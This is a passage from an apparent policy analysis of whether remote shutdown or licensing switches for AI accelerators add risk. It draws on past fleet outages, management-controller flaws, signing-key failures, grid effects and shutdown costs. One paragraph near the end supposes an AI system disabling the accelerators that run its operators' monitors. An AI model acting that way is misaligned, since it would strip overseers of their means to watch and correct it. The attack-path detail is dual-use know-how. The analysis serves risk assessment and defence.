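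| Viasat modems, February 2022 | Intruders ran a wiping program from the management network | Tens of thousands of modems | About 2 hours | Some remotely; nearly 30,000 replacements shipped | For Enercon's turbines, half in 26 days and over 95% in 54 |
| US routers, October 2023 | Malware, probably through corrupted firmware | Probably near 179,000 (first estimate over 600,000) | Up to 72 hours | Replacement | Unclear |
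| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty pattern file | 8.5 million computers | 78 minutes | Mostly by hand on each machine | Over 97% in under 6 days; about 99% in under 11 |
| Polish wind and solar farms, December 2025 | Intruders corrupted firmware and deleted files | Equipment at 30 or more sites | One day, after weeks of preparation | Probably on site | Unclear |
| Smaller Polish heating plant, December 2025 | Intruders stopped and locked controllers | Several controllers and ten network devices | Under 5 hours | On site, from backups | Short outage; no customers lost service |

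Past shutdowns show fairly clearly that one path can disable a whole fleet of devices. This has happened several times, through an intrusion and through an honest mistake, and twice it took two hours or less. Calling a remote mass shutdown of accelerators only theoretical therefore requires a reason why accelerators would be different.

Recovery times vary much more, from a short outage at one plant to nearly eight weeks for some wind farms. They depend more on whether a repair could reach the devices than on how many failed. CrowdStrike's file hit more than 200 times as many devices as the attack on Viasat, yet its customers finished most of the repairs in a week. Their machines were mostly in offices and data centers where staff could reach them, and the fix was to delete one file.

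### How far the comparison reaches accelerators

Accelerators are easier to reach for repair than satellite modems because large numbers of them sit in a single building with technicians on site, but the repair time still depends heavily on the method. Suppose, for illustration, that a data center has 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers, and a technician needs 20 minutes to fix each server by hand. The work would take about 4,170 hours, or a little over ten days for fifty technicians working eight hours a day. If an operator could instead reload the firmware through the management controllers, at five minutes a server and 500 servers at a time, the job would take about two hours.

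Delta's recovery provides a rough check. If its staff reset those 40,000 servers over about the same five days that the airline was losing money, they reset 8,000 a day. At that rate, 12,500 servers would take less than two days. But Delta's staff only had to delete a file from working hardware. Replacing failed accelerators or rewriting their firmware memory would be slower, and some servers would probably need several attempts.

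Guards and fences don't help against an attack that arrives over the network. Private networks help more, but relying on them is risky. Viasat's attackers went through a trusted management network, and in Poland attackers used a private mobile network to get from a wind farm to a heating plant. Each network kept outsiders out until attackers got into one of its devices, and from there they could reach the others.

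The more important protection is that accelerators in different data centers don't share a management network. Skylogic ran one network for all of the affected modems, and the damage didn't spread beyond it. To disable accelerators at 20 companies, attackers would have to break into 20 management networks, and each break-in would give the other companies some warning. The companies may still share weaknesses, as the Polish farms shared default passwords and the same brand of firewall, but large cloud companies are presumably more careful than the operators of a remote substation.

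CrowdStrike got past these boundaries because its customers had allowed it to send files straight to their computers. Accelerator makers usually have no such permission, so today a broken release would spread only as fast as operators chose to install it. A system of remote stop commands or centrally issued licenses would bring accelerator makers closer to CrowdStrike's position, because it would need a route that works at every data center and that operators can't refuse. This is the strongest support the past cases give critics of an off-switch.

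Uniformity also makes accelerators more vulnerable. The Polish attackers needed a different method for each type of equipment, and they moved on when a password or a device didn't match what they expected. A data center built for AI may have tens of thousands of identical accelerators running the same firmware with the same settings. Rohlf's point that a shared bug makes attacks easier applies here, but identical machines are also easier to repair, because one tested fix should work on all of them if there is still a way to deliver it.

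Data-center accelerators would be much harder to replace than Viasat's modems. Viasat could ship tens of thousands of modems in five weeks because they are cheap household devices that a factory can make in quantity. An accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars, and makers have often sold their output months ahead. If an attack permanently disabled 100,000 of them, no warehouse would hold enough spares. Software could conceivably cause physical damage too. In March 2010 Nvidia withdrew a graphics driver after owners reported that it stopped their cards' fans from speeding up during some games, and a few blamed it for ruining their cards. Modern accelerators have hardware protection against overheating, and nobody has publicly shown that a remote command could get around it in a data center.

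The turbines in Germany and Poland kept making electricity because the attackers had disabled the equipment that connected them to their operators. Halting accelerators would stop the computing itself, because they are the machines that do it.

The last difference favors the designers. The Viasat attackers wiped storage, and those at the Polish farms loaded broken firmware. An off-switch of the kind Petrie describes would do neither, because an expired license leaves the firmware intact. A mistaken shutdown could end as soon as the authority issued fresh licenses, without anyone opening a server. But if the authority lost its signing key and every backup copy, nobody could license chips of Petrie's embedded design again, because the public key in their circuits can't be changed. The wiped modems and broken locks are therefore better evidence about shutdowns through firmware, a route accelerators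 already have, than about an off-switch. They apply to the off-switch if someone reaches the firmware through it, or if the license software has a bug that corrupts the chip.

### Tests that would settle it

None of these cases can show how an accelerator would behave, but its maker could find out fairly cheaply. For each model on sale, the maker's engineers could load a deliberately broken firmware release with a valid signature onto a few hundred spare servers. They would then try to restore the chips using only a data center's remote tools, and record how many came back, how long each took, and how many needed someone to open the server. Only the maker can run this test in full, because nobody else can sign the firmware.

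In 2018 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published guidelines for firmware that can protect itself, detect corruption and recover. A device can recover by loading a protected spare copy of its firmware when the main copy fails. If accelerators could do this reliably, a shutdown through firmware would be much more like CrowdStrike's outage than Viasat's, and a well-prepared data center could be running again within hours or days. But if even 5% of them needed new parts, a site with 100,000 accelerators would have to find 5,000 replacements while every other victim needed the same parts.

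Makers could also publish a list of every signed command that permanently changes a chip, such as one that burns a fuse, and explain which ones a remote party can trigger. Independent laboratories could check the list against chips they bought themselves. A short list of commands that all require physical access would remove much of the worry about permanent damage. Firms keep some of these details secret to make attacks harder, so they might agree to show the full list only to trusted reviewers.

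How far a bad release could spread depends partly on how operators install firmware. A survey could ask the largest operators how long they take to install new accelerator firmware on half of their machines, and whether any of it installs automatically. If most take weeks, a faulty release would probably fail on some operator's test machines long before it reached most accelerators. If several of the largest install it within a day, one bad signature could stop a large share of the world's accelerators before anyone worked out what was wrong.

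## Whether data centers already run this risk

Data centers already have several ways to stop machines remotely, and someone who misused one could disable thousands of accelerators. The fair way to judge a governance switch is by how much risk it adds to what already exists. The existing methods differ mainly in how many separate owners a single compromise could affect.

| Path | Who controls it | Owners that one compromise reaches | How a stopped machine comes back |
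|---|---|---|---|
| Management controller | The server's operator, using firmware from the server maker | Usually one | Remotely if the server is only switched off; by hand if its firmware is damaged |
| Accelerator firmware and drivers | The chip maker signs them; the operator installs them | Every owner who installs the bad release | Drivers remotely; damaged firmware may need a technician or a new part |
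| Container and cluster software | The operator or its customer | Usually one, though many run the same code | Staff reinstall it remotely |
| Cloud control system | The cloud operator | One operator and all its customers | The operator reverses the change |
| Power and cooling | The building's operator | Every tenant in the building | Staff restore the supply and restart the machines |

### Management controllers

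An intruder who takes over a server's management controller can do almost anything to the server, including replace its firmware. *Remotely Bricking a Server* describes a December 2018 demonstration by Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security. The company's researchers used access to a server's operating system to corrupt the firmware of both the server and its management controller. The server could no longer start, and the remote recovery tools failed too, because they run on the controller. Eclypsium filmed the attack on one machine but warned that attackers could plant the same code across a data center and set it to run everywhere at once.

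SecurityWeek reported that staff can recover a server from such an attack, but only by physically connecting to a chip on each machine and installing new firmware. The demonstration did not damage any accelerators. In principle, technicians could move them to working servers, but a site that lost 12,500 servers would have nowhere to put them.

Many server makers build their management controllers on firmware from the same suppliers. More than a dozen use MegaRAC, made by AMI. In March 2025, Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, CVE-2024-54085, that lets an attacker take full control of a controller without logging in. On the industry's ten-point severity scale, Eclypsium scored the flaw 10 for controllers exposed directly to the internet and at least 9.4 for those reachable only from a neighboring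 network.

SecurityWeek named HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo as makers of affected servers. One model that Eclypsium tested, HPE's Cray XD670, holds eight data-center GPUs. Eclypsium judged that full control would let an attacker force servers to restart endlessly until someone intervened on site, or raise voltages high enough to destroy parts. Nobody appears to have publicly destroyed an accelerator this way.

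On June 25, 2025, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It was the first management-controller flaw in the catalog, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. CISA cited evidence of active exploitation but gave no details, so the listing doesn't show whether attackers shut anything down. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* lists a July 16 deadline for federal agencies to fix affected equipment or stop using it.

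AMI has released a fix, but each server maker has to build it into its own update, and each owner has to take machines out of service to install it. A single release can therefore put a flaw in many companies' servers, which then have to be repaired company by company. Backup sites may not help. In 2023 Eclypsium warned that earlier MegaRAC flaws could also be present in a cloud provider's fallback data centers in other regions.

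Researchers found many more flaws in 2026. In August, HD Moore, co-founder of the security company runZero, presented 123 of them across eight vendors' products, and most still had no fix, according to Kerner's *Out of band, out of mind*. Some were in OpenBMC, an open-source controller firmware. Supermicro, Intel, Google and Nvidia's BlueField network processors all use it, so one mistake there affects all of them. In April, Cisco fixed a flaw in its own controllers that would have let an outsider become administrator. Help Net Security's *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords (CVE-2026-20093)* (2026) reported no known attacks using it at the time.

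An attacker must still reach each controller, but many owners leave theirs on the public internet, against good practice. Moore (2026), in *Lights Out*, counted 83,659 management controllers that answered from the internet, excluding suspected decoys. In a separate scan, the security firm Lava found about 24,650 controllers that gave out data an attacker could use to guess their passwords offline (The Hacker News, *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login*, 2026). Lava could recover more than 30% of those passwords from common word lists and factory formats. Some of the exposed servers belonged to GPU providers that had never changed the factory password.

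Neither scan shows how many accelerators are in the servers these controllers manage. The largest AI data centers are probably better protected, since their operators have large security teams and a lot to lose. But private networks aren't necessarily safe. On the internal networks that runZero sampled, the new flaws Moore reported raised the share of controllers an intruder could enter without cracking a password from about 12% to about a third. Eclypsium's chief executive told SecurityWeek that attackers could get around network isolation by infecting the controller from the server it manages.

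### One maker's signature

The chip maker's signed updates come closest to the reach of a governance switch, because one signing key covers every accelerator of the same model. Companies have sometimes lost signing keys. In 2022 a criminal group broke into Nvidia and leaked two expired certificates for signing Windows software, which other criminals then used to make malware look like Nvidia's software. There is no public sign that the group obtained the keys for GPU firmware. In 2023 another group leaked keys that the computer maker MSI used to sign firmware for dozens of its products.

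Makers can also sign files they shouldn't, and may leave them valid for years. Ars Technica's *Microsoft’s Secure Boot has been broken for a decade* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm ESET found 11 startup files that were known to be defective but still carried a valid Microsoft signature, at least one of them from 2013. Computers use that signature to decide which software may run at startup, so an attacker could use the old files to get past the check. As far as is known, nobody has used these files to shut down computers, but they show that a signer's error can persist on every machine that trusts the signer long after someone has noticed the defect.

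Keeping a signing key secure doesn't protect a device that checks signatures badly. In January 2026 Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* described two flaws that could let someone with administrator rights install altered firmware on some of its management controllers. Binarly, the security firm that presented the research, warned that malicious firmware could survive when an operator wipes a server for a new customer.

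Operators protect themselves mainly by trying a release on a few machines first. This works less well against a malicious release that runs normally for two months and then stops every chip on a chosen date, because operators would see nothing wrong during the trials. Most operators might have installed the release by that date.

Operators can reinstall a damaged driver remotely as long as the server starts. Accelerator makers haven't published how often damaged firmware would stop a device from accepting a new copy.

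### Software that many clouds share

Most AI work in the cloud runs in containers, packages that hold a program and the files it needs. Nvidia's Container Toolkit connects them to the GPUs. In July 2025 Nvidia published a fix for CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the toolkit that let a malicious container break out and take full control of the server it ran on. Nvidia rated the flaw's severity 9.0 out of 10. Wiz, the security company that found the flaw, calls the toolkit the backbone of many GPU services at all the major clouds (*NVIDIAScape*) and estimated that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments (The Hacker News, 2025).

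That percentage counts cloud environments, not chips. An attacker also couldn't have used the flaw to send one command to all the chips. They would have needed to run a container on each server, for example by renting capacity from each cloud, and customers get only the servers the cloud assigns them. Still, the attack didn't depend on anyone carelessly exposing a server to the internet, since clouds let paying customers run containers. Wiz was mainly worried about theft, because an attacker could have read or altered the data and AI models of other customers on the same machine.

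Someone with full control of a server could also erase its disks or stop its accelerators. Operators could usually repair that by reinstalling the software remotely, unless the intruder also damaged the management controller, as Eclypsium did in 2018. Wiz reported the flaw to Nvidia on May 17, two months before the fix came out. Every cloud that used the affected versions was vulnerable during those two months, but each could then apply the fix without waiting for the others.

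Cluster software, which assigns work to servers, can spread a mistake faster within one company. Nvidia's GPU Operator, for instance, automatically installs the container toolkit on every GPU server in a cluster. An administrator who approved a bad version could stop a whole cluster in an afternoon, though other companies' clusters would keep running. Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service, installs another shared program on the same servers.

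### Cloud controls, power and cooling

A large cloud company can already stop more accelerators at once than most intruders could. Its control system starts and stops servers, assigns them to customers and cuts off accounts. In June 2025 a faulty policy record crashed part of Google Cloud's control system in regions around the world within minutes. Most machines that were already running stayed up, and engineers restored most of the service within hours.

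Flaws in this software can also give customers powers they shouldn't have. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes one in Ironic, a program that clouds use to set up physical servers. A user with permission to deploy a server could send commands to its management controller. The user might then have been able to cause the damage that Eclypsium demonstrated, though only on machines they were allowed to deploy. Many organizations run OpenStack's free software, but each runs its own copy.

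Governments can put pressure on this path too. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off the email and messaging accounts of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored the accounts within days, after Nayara went to court. A foreign company that rents accelerators from an American cloud therefore already faces much of the political risk that a license authority would create. Export licensing would extend that risk to companies that own their accelerators, which mostly don't face it now.

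Operators can also remotely cut power to a rack through the power distribution units that feed its servers. Moore's scan found 875 of these units reachable from the internet, compared with 83,659 management controllers, but it doesn't show what equipment the units feed. Cooling failures are a less direct way to shut down a building. Accelerators slow down or switch off when they get too hot, so a failed cooling system can stop a building without damaging them. During a heat wave in July 2022, cooling failures forced Google and Oracle to shut down some equipment in London.

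Cutting the power to a shared building would stop every tenant's machines, but only in that building. Power and cooling failures leave the firmware intact, so most accelerators would work again once staff restored the supply and restarted the servers, though a few parts usually fail in a large restart.

### Putting a number on the added risk

A switch adds risk only when someone uses it to stop chips that they could not otherwise have stopped. If an attacker would have caused the same shutdown through a management controller, the switch has added nothing. In a simple model, the added risk is

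$$\Delta R = p \times (N_{\text{switch}} - N_{\text{existing}})$$

Here $p$ is the yearly chance that someone abuses the switch to cause a shutdown that existing paths would not have allowed. $N_{\text{switch}}$ is the number of chips the abuse would stop, and $N_{\text{existing}}$ is the number the same person could have stopped without the switch. The result is the average number of additional chips stopped each year.

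Suppose that 10 million AI chips depend on one switch, and that ten large cloud companies each own 500,000 of them. Each company has a 1% chance a year that an intruder stops all its chips through its management network. Even without the switch, such intrusions would stop an average of $10 \times 0.01 \times 500{,}000 = 50{,}000$ chips a year. Now suppose there is a 0.1% chance a year that someone abuses the switch to stop all 10 million chips, and that the same person could otherwise have stopped only one company's chips. The switch would then add an average of $0.001 \times (10{,}000{,}000 - 500{,}000) = 9{,}500$ stopped chips a year, an increase of 19%.

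These numbers are all invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the same attacker could already have stopped 8 million chips through a bad signed update, the switch would add only 2,000 chips a year, or 4%, to the expected number stopped. If the chance of abuse were 1%, as high as the chance of a break-in at one of the companies, the switch would add 95,000 chips a year and nearly triple the total.

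Averages also hide how many companies would stop at once. In the example, the chance that intruders stop all ten cloud companies in the same year is $0.01^{10}$, or $10^{-20}$, if the break-ins are independent. They wouldn't be fully independent, since several of the companies may run the same controller firmware, but the chance would probably still be far below the switch's 0.1%. A switch that adds only a fifth to the average could therefore account for nearly all the risk of all ten stopping at once. That risk probably matters more than the average to someone deciding whether to permit a switch.

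The type of switch also changes $p$. For licenses, $p$ comes mostly from outages, mistakes and deliberate refusals to renew, because a stolen license key would mainly let more chips run. Few existing paths let one body halt chips in many companies by mistake or by refusing to act. Much of a licensing system's added risk would therefore remain even if the key were well protected.

### Whether operators have already accepted the risk

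Supporters of a switch can reasonably say that data centers already face this kind of risk. Operators buy servers containing a second computer that can disable the server, and they install firmware from makers whose signing keys cover every customer. They kept buying after Eclypsium's demonstration and after CISA confirmed attacks on MegaRAC. A security module of the kind CNAS proposes might even lower the existing risk, because it would refuse altered firmware. If so, critics who object to a switch but leave management controllers on default passwords are focusing on the smaller risk.

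The argument is strongest for signed updates, the existing path that most clearly crosses company boundaries. It is weaker for the other paths, because an attacker would have to break into one company after another. But where companies share code such as MegaRAC or OpenBMC, the same method may work at each one.

Critics can add that owners can remedy existing flaws by putting management controllers on a separate network, giving each one its own password and installing fixes. An owner who distrusts a maker's new firmware can keep the old version, but will miss security repairs. Licensing would take away the most basic remedy, isolation, because a licensed chip would halt if its owner kept it cut off from the license authority. Carrying licenses in by hand would protect the chip from a network attack but not from an authority that stopped issuing them.

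No law requires servers to use MegaRAC, so an operator can buy from a maker that doesn't use it. But a switch meant to stop smugglers would have to be required on every controlled chip, so buyers couldn't reduce their risk of sharing a failure with everyone else by choosing a different supplier.

"Already accepted" also overstates what operators agreed to. They accept management controllers because they need them to run thousands of servers, and firmware updates because chips need repairs. Operators benefit from taking those risks, but most of the benefit of a governance switch would go to the public, so their tolerance of the existing paths is weak evidence that they would accept this one. Governments impose such burdens on companies in other fields, sometimes rightly, but they have to justify them by the benefit, not by the risks companies already accept.

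On the evidence so far, management controllers are probably the more likely cause of a serious shutdown at any single company, because attackers have already used flaws in them. But they don't give much support to the claim that a switch reaching every company would add little risk. Supporters of that claim would have to compare the switch to signed updates instead, and the strength of that comparison depends on how quickly a bad update would spread.

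### An audit of paths between companies

Independent auditors could replace much of this argument with measurements. For each accelerator model, they would list every key, account and service that could stop the chip or the server around it. They would record who controls each one, whether the chip's owner must act before it takes effect, and how many chips it could stop within a day. Support contracts deserve particular attention because a server maker may keep remote access to its customers' machines, which could let a shutdown spread between companies, and the customers may have forgotten about that access.

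In the formula, $N_{\text{existing}}$ would be the largest number of chips that any one party could already stop across company boundaries. If auditors found that a chip maker, support company or software supplier could stop most of the world's accelerators within a day, supporters would be right that a well-guarded switch adds little risk, and the existing weakness would need urgent repair even if the proposal were dropped. If no party could stop more than a few percent without the owners' help, a mandatory switch would create a danger that data centers don't face today.

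Auditors would also need to know whether each accelerator can restore itself from a protected copy of its firmware, as NIST's guidelines describe. If it can, operators would recover quickly from a bad signed update, and the shutdown switch would look worse by comparison unless it were as easy to reverse. If it can't, data centers already risk losing chips permanently through the update path. A license that merely expires wouldn't add to that permanent damage, but it could still stop many more chips at once.

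Operators and makers might refuse to publish such a list because it would show attackers where to look. They could give the details to a few cleared auditors and publish only summary figures, such as the largest share of a fleet that one outside party could stop. Governments could require this before they require a switch, and it would be worth doing even if they never build one.

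## What a fleet-wide shutdown would cost

Auditors could count the chips that one party can stop, but deciding whether to permit a kill switch also requires a rough estimate of the damage a shutdown would do. NVIDIA warned that kill switches would undermine "global digital infrastructure". Supporters can reply that large clouds already fail now and then, and that the economy recovers. The damage depends on how many chips fail from the same cause, what they are being used for, and how long they stay down.

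### How concentrated AI computing is

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimates the total computing power of the AI chips that makers have sold. It measures this in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Adding up its quarterly figures through late 2025 gives these approximate shares.

| Chip designer | H100 equivalents sold | Share |
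|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 11.4 million | 63% |
| Google | 3.1 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 1.9 million | 10% |
| AMD | 1.0 million | 6% |
| Huawei | 0.7 million | 4% |

A bad firmware release for one model would stop only part of its maker's share. Nvidia's two main Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, made up a little over a third of the total, and the H100 and H200 about a quarter. But if the United States required a switch on every American-designed chip and put one authority in charge of the switches, about 96% of the computing power in the table would eventually depend on that authority as owners replaced their older chips.

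These shares may already have shifted. Epoch AI finds that total computing power is growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, roughly 70% of the computing power in use today was sold after the period these figures cover.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google at about 25% and all Chinese companies together at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. A failure inside one of these owners could stop at most about a quarter of the total. A failure at Nvidia could stop more, because Nvidia supplied most of the AI computing power at the four owners other than Google. A customer who rents from two of those four as a precaution may still depend on one chip maker.

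Losing any single data center would matter less than a fleet-wide shutdown. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824 MW. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The site figures are estimates, and about one in five is probably off by a factor of more than 1.4. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that all AI chips together already needed more than 10,000 MW in January 2026, so destroying the largest site would remove roughly a tenth of that or less.

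### What depends on the chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes three main uses of chips at the big companies: renting them to customers, training and running the companies' own models, and powering products such as search features and the systems that choose ads and posts. Epoch can't tell which use is largest. It estimates that three of the best-known AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, together probably had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025.

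Developers save a training run's progress at intervals, so in a shutdown they would lose the work since the last save and the time until the chips worked again. Customers' requests to chatbots and ad systems during the shutdown would be lost permanently. Email, bank ledgers and most websites run on ordinary processors and would keep working unless the shutdown also damaged the servers.

A shutdown would hurt some developers more than others. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which rely largely on Nvidia chips. Anthropic rents mainly from Google and Amazon, which also design their own. If only Nvidia chips shut down, Anthropic could probably keep more of its service running, but it would lose that advantage if all American chips shut down.

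Most of the equipment on Nvidia's list, from hospital scanners to air-traffic radar, would generally keep working if only data-center accelerators stopped, because its GPUs are inside it or nearby. Supercomputers are the clear exception because many use the same accelerators as AI data centers. City traffic systems might or might not keep working, depending on whether the city analyzes camera footage on its own server or through a rented cloud service.

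The list applies more to a faulty driver than to a switch limited to data-center chips, because Nvidia builds drivers for several product lines from much of the same code. Even then, a faulty driver would probably reach hospital scanners late, if at all, because makers of medical equipment test software before installing it.

The harder cases are essential services that send their data to a model in a distant data center. No public register lists the hospitals, emergency dispatchers or utilities that do this, and it is unclear how many of them could go back to working without the model. Radiologists can still read scans unaided, but a hospital that had cut its staff because of AI might take days to clear the backlog.

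### What happens to the power grid

A shutdown could also affect people who have never used AI. On the evening of July 10, 2024, data centers in Northern Virginia stopped drawing about 1,500 MW from the grid at almost the same moment. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, explained why in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

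A protective device on a 230-kilovolt line failed. The line's controls tried to restore it three times from each end, but the fault was still there each time. Nearby customers saw six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting 42 to 66 milliseconds, with voltage falling to between 25% and 40% of normal. The grid's protection cleared every fault correctly, and no utility equipment disconnected the data centers.

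The data centers disconnected themselves. Many had a control that counted voltage disturbances and typically moved the site to backup power after three within a minute. The site then stayed on backup until someone switched it back by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and at that moment about 1,260 MW of load left the grid and did not return for hours.

Grids store very little electricity, so generators have to match demand from moment to moment. When a large load disappears, the generators are producing too much power, and the surplus makes them spin faster, which raises the grid's frequency above its normal 60 hertz (Hz). Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. If either rises too far, protective equipment can disconnect generators or other customers, which spreads the disturbance. Operators have long planned for the sudden loss of a power plant,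 but not for a loss of demand on this scale.

In July 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and settled in about four minutes. Voltage reached 107% of its nominal level, and to lower it, operators switched off equipment that supports voltage. NERC judged that neither rise had threatened the grid. It advised operators to study how much load a fault could disconnect, require computer models of large customers' behavior, and agree on how quickly those customers may reconnect, because a gigawatt of load returning all at once would also cause problems.

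A larger loss followed two years later, on July 22, 2026, when a fault on another line in Northern Virginia led data centers to drop 2,970 MW, according to PJM, which runs the grid there. The resulting high voltage caused a second group of data centers to drop another 1,099 MW. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4%, and operators restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes. The second drop is more worrying because the first one caused it.

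In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an Amazon Web Services engineer writing in a personal capacity, says the campuses reacted together because companies had copied the same protection settings from one to the next. In May 2026, NERC issued its highest level of alert, which calls for essential actions. In July, federal regulators ordered NERC to write binding standards for data centers. The first are due by December 31, but PJM doesn't expect rules on staying connected through disturbances until 2027.

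In both events the computers kept running on backup power. A chip shutdown would also cut demand, since an idle accelerator draws much less power than a busy one, but it would stop the computing. Rules requiring data centers to tolerate voltage dips wouldn't prevent this, because the cause would be unrelated to the grid. NERC's advice on modeling sudden losses of load and controlling its return would still help.

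Shutting down even one site could matter to the grid. Epoch AI usually adds about 20% to the electricity used for computing at Amazon's sites to account for cooling and other overhead, which would bring New Carlisle to roughly 1,240 MW at full load. If all its chips stopped, the grid would lose about as much demand, once the cooling wound down, as it did at the third dip in 2024.

In 2024, a loss of 1,500 MW of demand raised grid frequency by 0.047 Hz, and the grid could probably tolerate the rise from a much larger loss. At the same ratio, losing 10,000 MW of demand from the eastern grid would raise frequency by about 0.3 Hz, still below the 60.5 Hz or so at which generators there may start to disconnect. But this scaling is crude, and high voltage is likely to cause problems first because data centers are concentrated in a few places. Grid operators could test this by simulating the loss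 of every accelerator in Northern Virginia within one second.

### What a cloud outage costs

Amazon Web Services (AWS) had an outage of about 14 and a half hours in its Northern Virginia region in October 2025. It lasted from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19 to 2:20 p.m. the next day, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Two automated systems tried to update the same data at once, according to Actuarial Review's *Amazon AWS and Microsoft AFD Outages*, and the fault stopped AWS's services from finding one another's addresses.

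Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) estimates that US companies lost between $500 million and $650 million. Parametrix monitors more than 7,000 online services and found disruption at about 30% of them. It separated a severe phase of 2 hours and 36 minutes, when core services were largely unavailable, from 7.5 hours when customers mainly had trouble starting new machines. Parametrix doesn't explain how it calculated the losses from downtime, and it sells outage insurance, so it benefits when outages look expensive.

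Three days after the outage, CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated that insurers might pay $38 million to $581 million, and thought the lower end more likely. It used a model of how a cloud failure affects insured companies, and estimated that the outage had affected nearly 70,000 organizations. The two loss estimates measure different things, because CyberCube counted only what insurers might pay, and many policies don't cover the first 8 to 12 hours of an outage.

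Actuarial Review puts the US cost of the 2024 CrowdStrike failure at more than $5 billion. Neither that failure nor the AWS outage closely matches a shutdown of accelerators. The AWS outage stopped ordinary services such as payments and ride-hailing, which a chip shutdown would mostly spare, but it was over within a day.

### An estimate for accelerators

No well-known published estimate exists of what it would cost to lose accelerators at many sites at once. Rental value gives a crude starting point. If the Nvidia chips operating at the end of 2025 totaled about 10 million H100 equivalents, and each rented for an illustrative $2 an hour, a one-day shutdown would waste about $480 million of computing, close to Parametrix's figure for the AWS outage. A week would waste about $3.4 billion. The fleet has grown since, so today's figures would be higher unless rental prices fell as fast.

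Customers would usually lose more than the rent, since they rent chips to earn more than they pay for them. But they could make up some of the work later, especially training.

Permanent damage would cost far more. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia had sold about 2.5 million B200 and B300 chips by late October 2025, worth roughly $100 billion at $37,000 per B200 and $43,000 per B300. It sold about 890,000 of them in the third quarter of 2025. At that pace, replacing them all would have taken nearly nine months of output, leaving nothing for other buyers. Replacing only 5% would cost about $5 billion and take about two weeks of output.

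A shutdown that operators could reverse within a few days therefore looks like a costly outage, probably in the billions of dollars. It would become a disaster if many chips needed replacing, if the grid failed with them, or if essential services had no other way to work. A serious estimate would need:

- the number of working chips of each model, by owner and by grid;
- how many of them one cause could stop, and how many would recover remotely, on site or only with new parts;
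- how much of their work could wait, and how much serves customers live;
- which essential services depend on them, and how long each could manage without them;
- how much spare capacity exists on other makers' chips, and how long it would take to move software there.

Cloud companies hold much of this information, but they treat it as commercially sensitive. A regulator could collect it confidentially and publish a range.

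### Who would gain

A rival state has the clearest motive. China owns only a small share of the world's AI computing power, and Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the leading source of new AI computing there. Stopping American-designed chips would therefore hurt the United States much more than China. A brief stop would gain China little in a technology race, but it could matter in the first days of a war, as Russia evidently thought when it attacked Viasat's modems. In peacetime China would have reasons to wait, because an attack would reveal its access, invite retaliation and end its chance to spy on the same data centers.

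Extortionists need damage they can undo, because a victim won't pay to recover a chip that can't be repaired. A switch that stops chips without harming them would suit extortionists better than corrupted firmware, but only if they could keep the chip maker or license authority from turning the chips back on. Stopping the whole fleet would also lead every affected government to pursue them. Threatening one company through its own management network is easier and attracts less attention.

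An AI system that shut down its operators' monitors would have to avoid halting itself, which is easier in a fleet that mixes chips from different makers. A model running on Google's chips could, in principle, disable the Nvidia accelerators that run the monitors, but it would still need a valid signature or control of the authority that issues licenses. AI agents can now find and exploit weaknesses in real networks with little human help, which makes an attempt easier for any of these attackers.

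## Whether expiring licenses remove the risk of everything failing at once

Stealing a licensing authority's signing key would do little to help someone shut down the world's accelerators. In Petrie's embedded design, a license can only add to a chip's allowance, so a thief could use the key only to keep chips running longer.

The theft would still make the switch useless, because every smuggled chip that accepts the key could run indefinitely. The authority couldn't cancel the key, since the manufacturer wires the key's public half into the circuit. Petrie prefers wiring it in to writing it into each chip after manufacture, which would leave room for mistakes and tampering. He would use different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would unlock only one batch.

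In the firmware version of the scheme, the chipmaker could replace the regulator's public key. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes storing that key in the signed firmware file, so an update could install a new one. The regulator would then have to sign licenses with both keys for a while, because dropping the old key immediately would halt every law-abiding data center that hadn't installed the update.

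Expiring licenses don't protect against a faulty or malicious firmware release. Even in the embedded design, some component has to carry the blocks' random numbers out of the chip and bring the licenses back. Petrie suggests a small processor on the chip, and argues that it needs less security because a block trusts nothing outside itself. This holds against smugglers, since corrupted delivery software can't forge a license. But that software could fail to deliver genuine licenses, and then every chip running it would halt when its allowance ran out.

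### When the licenses stop coming

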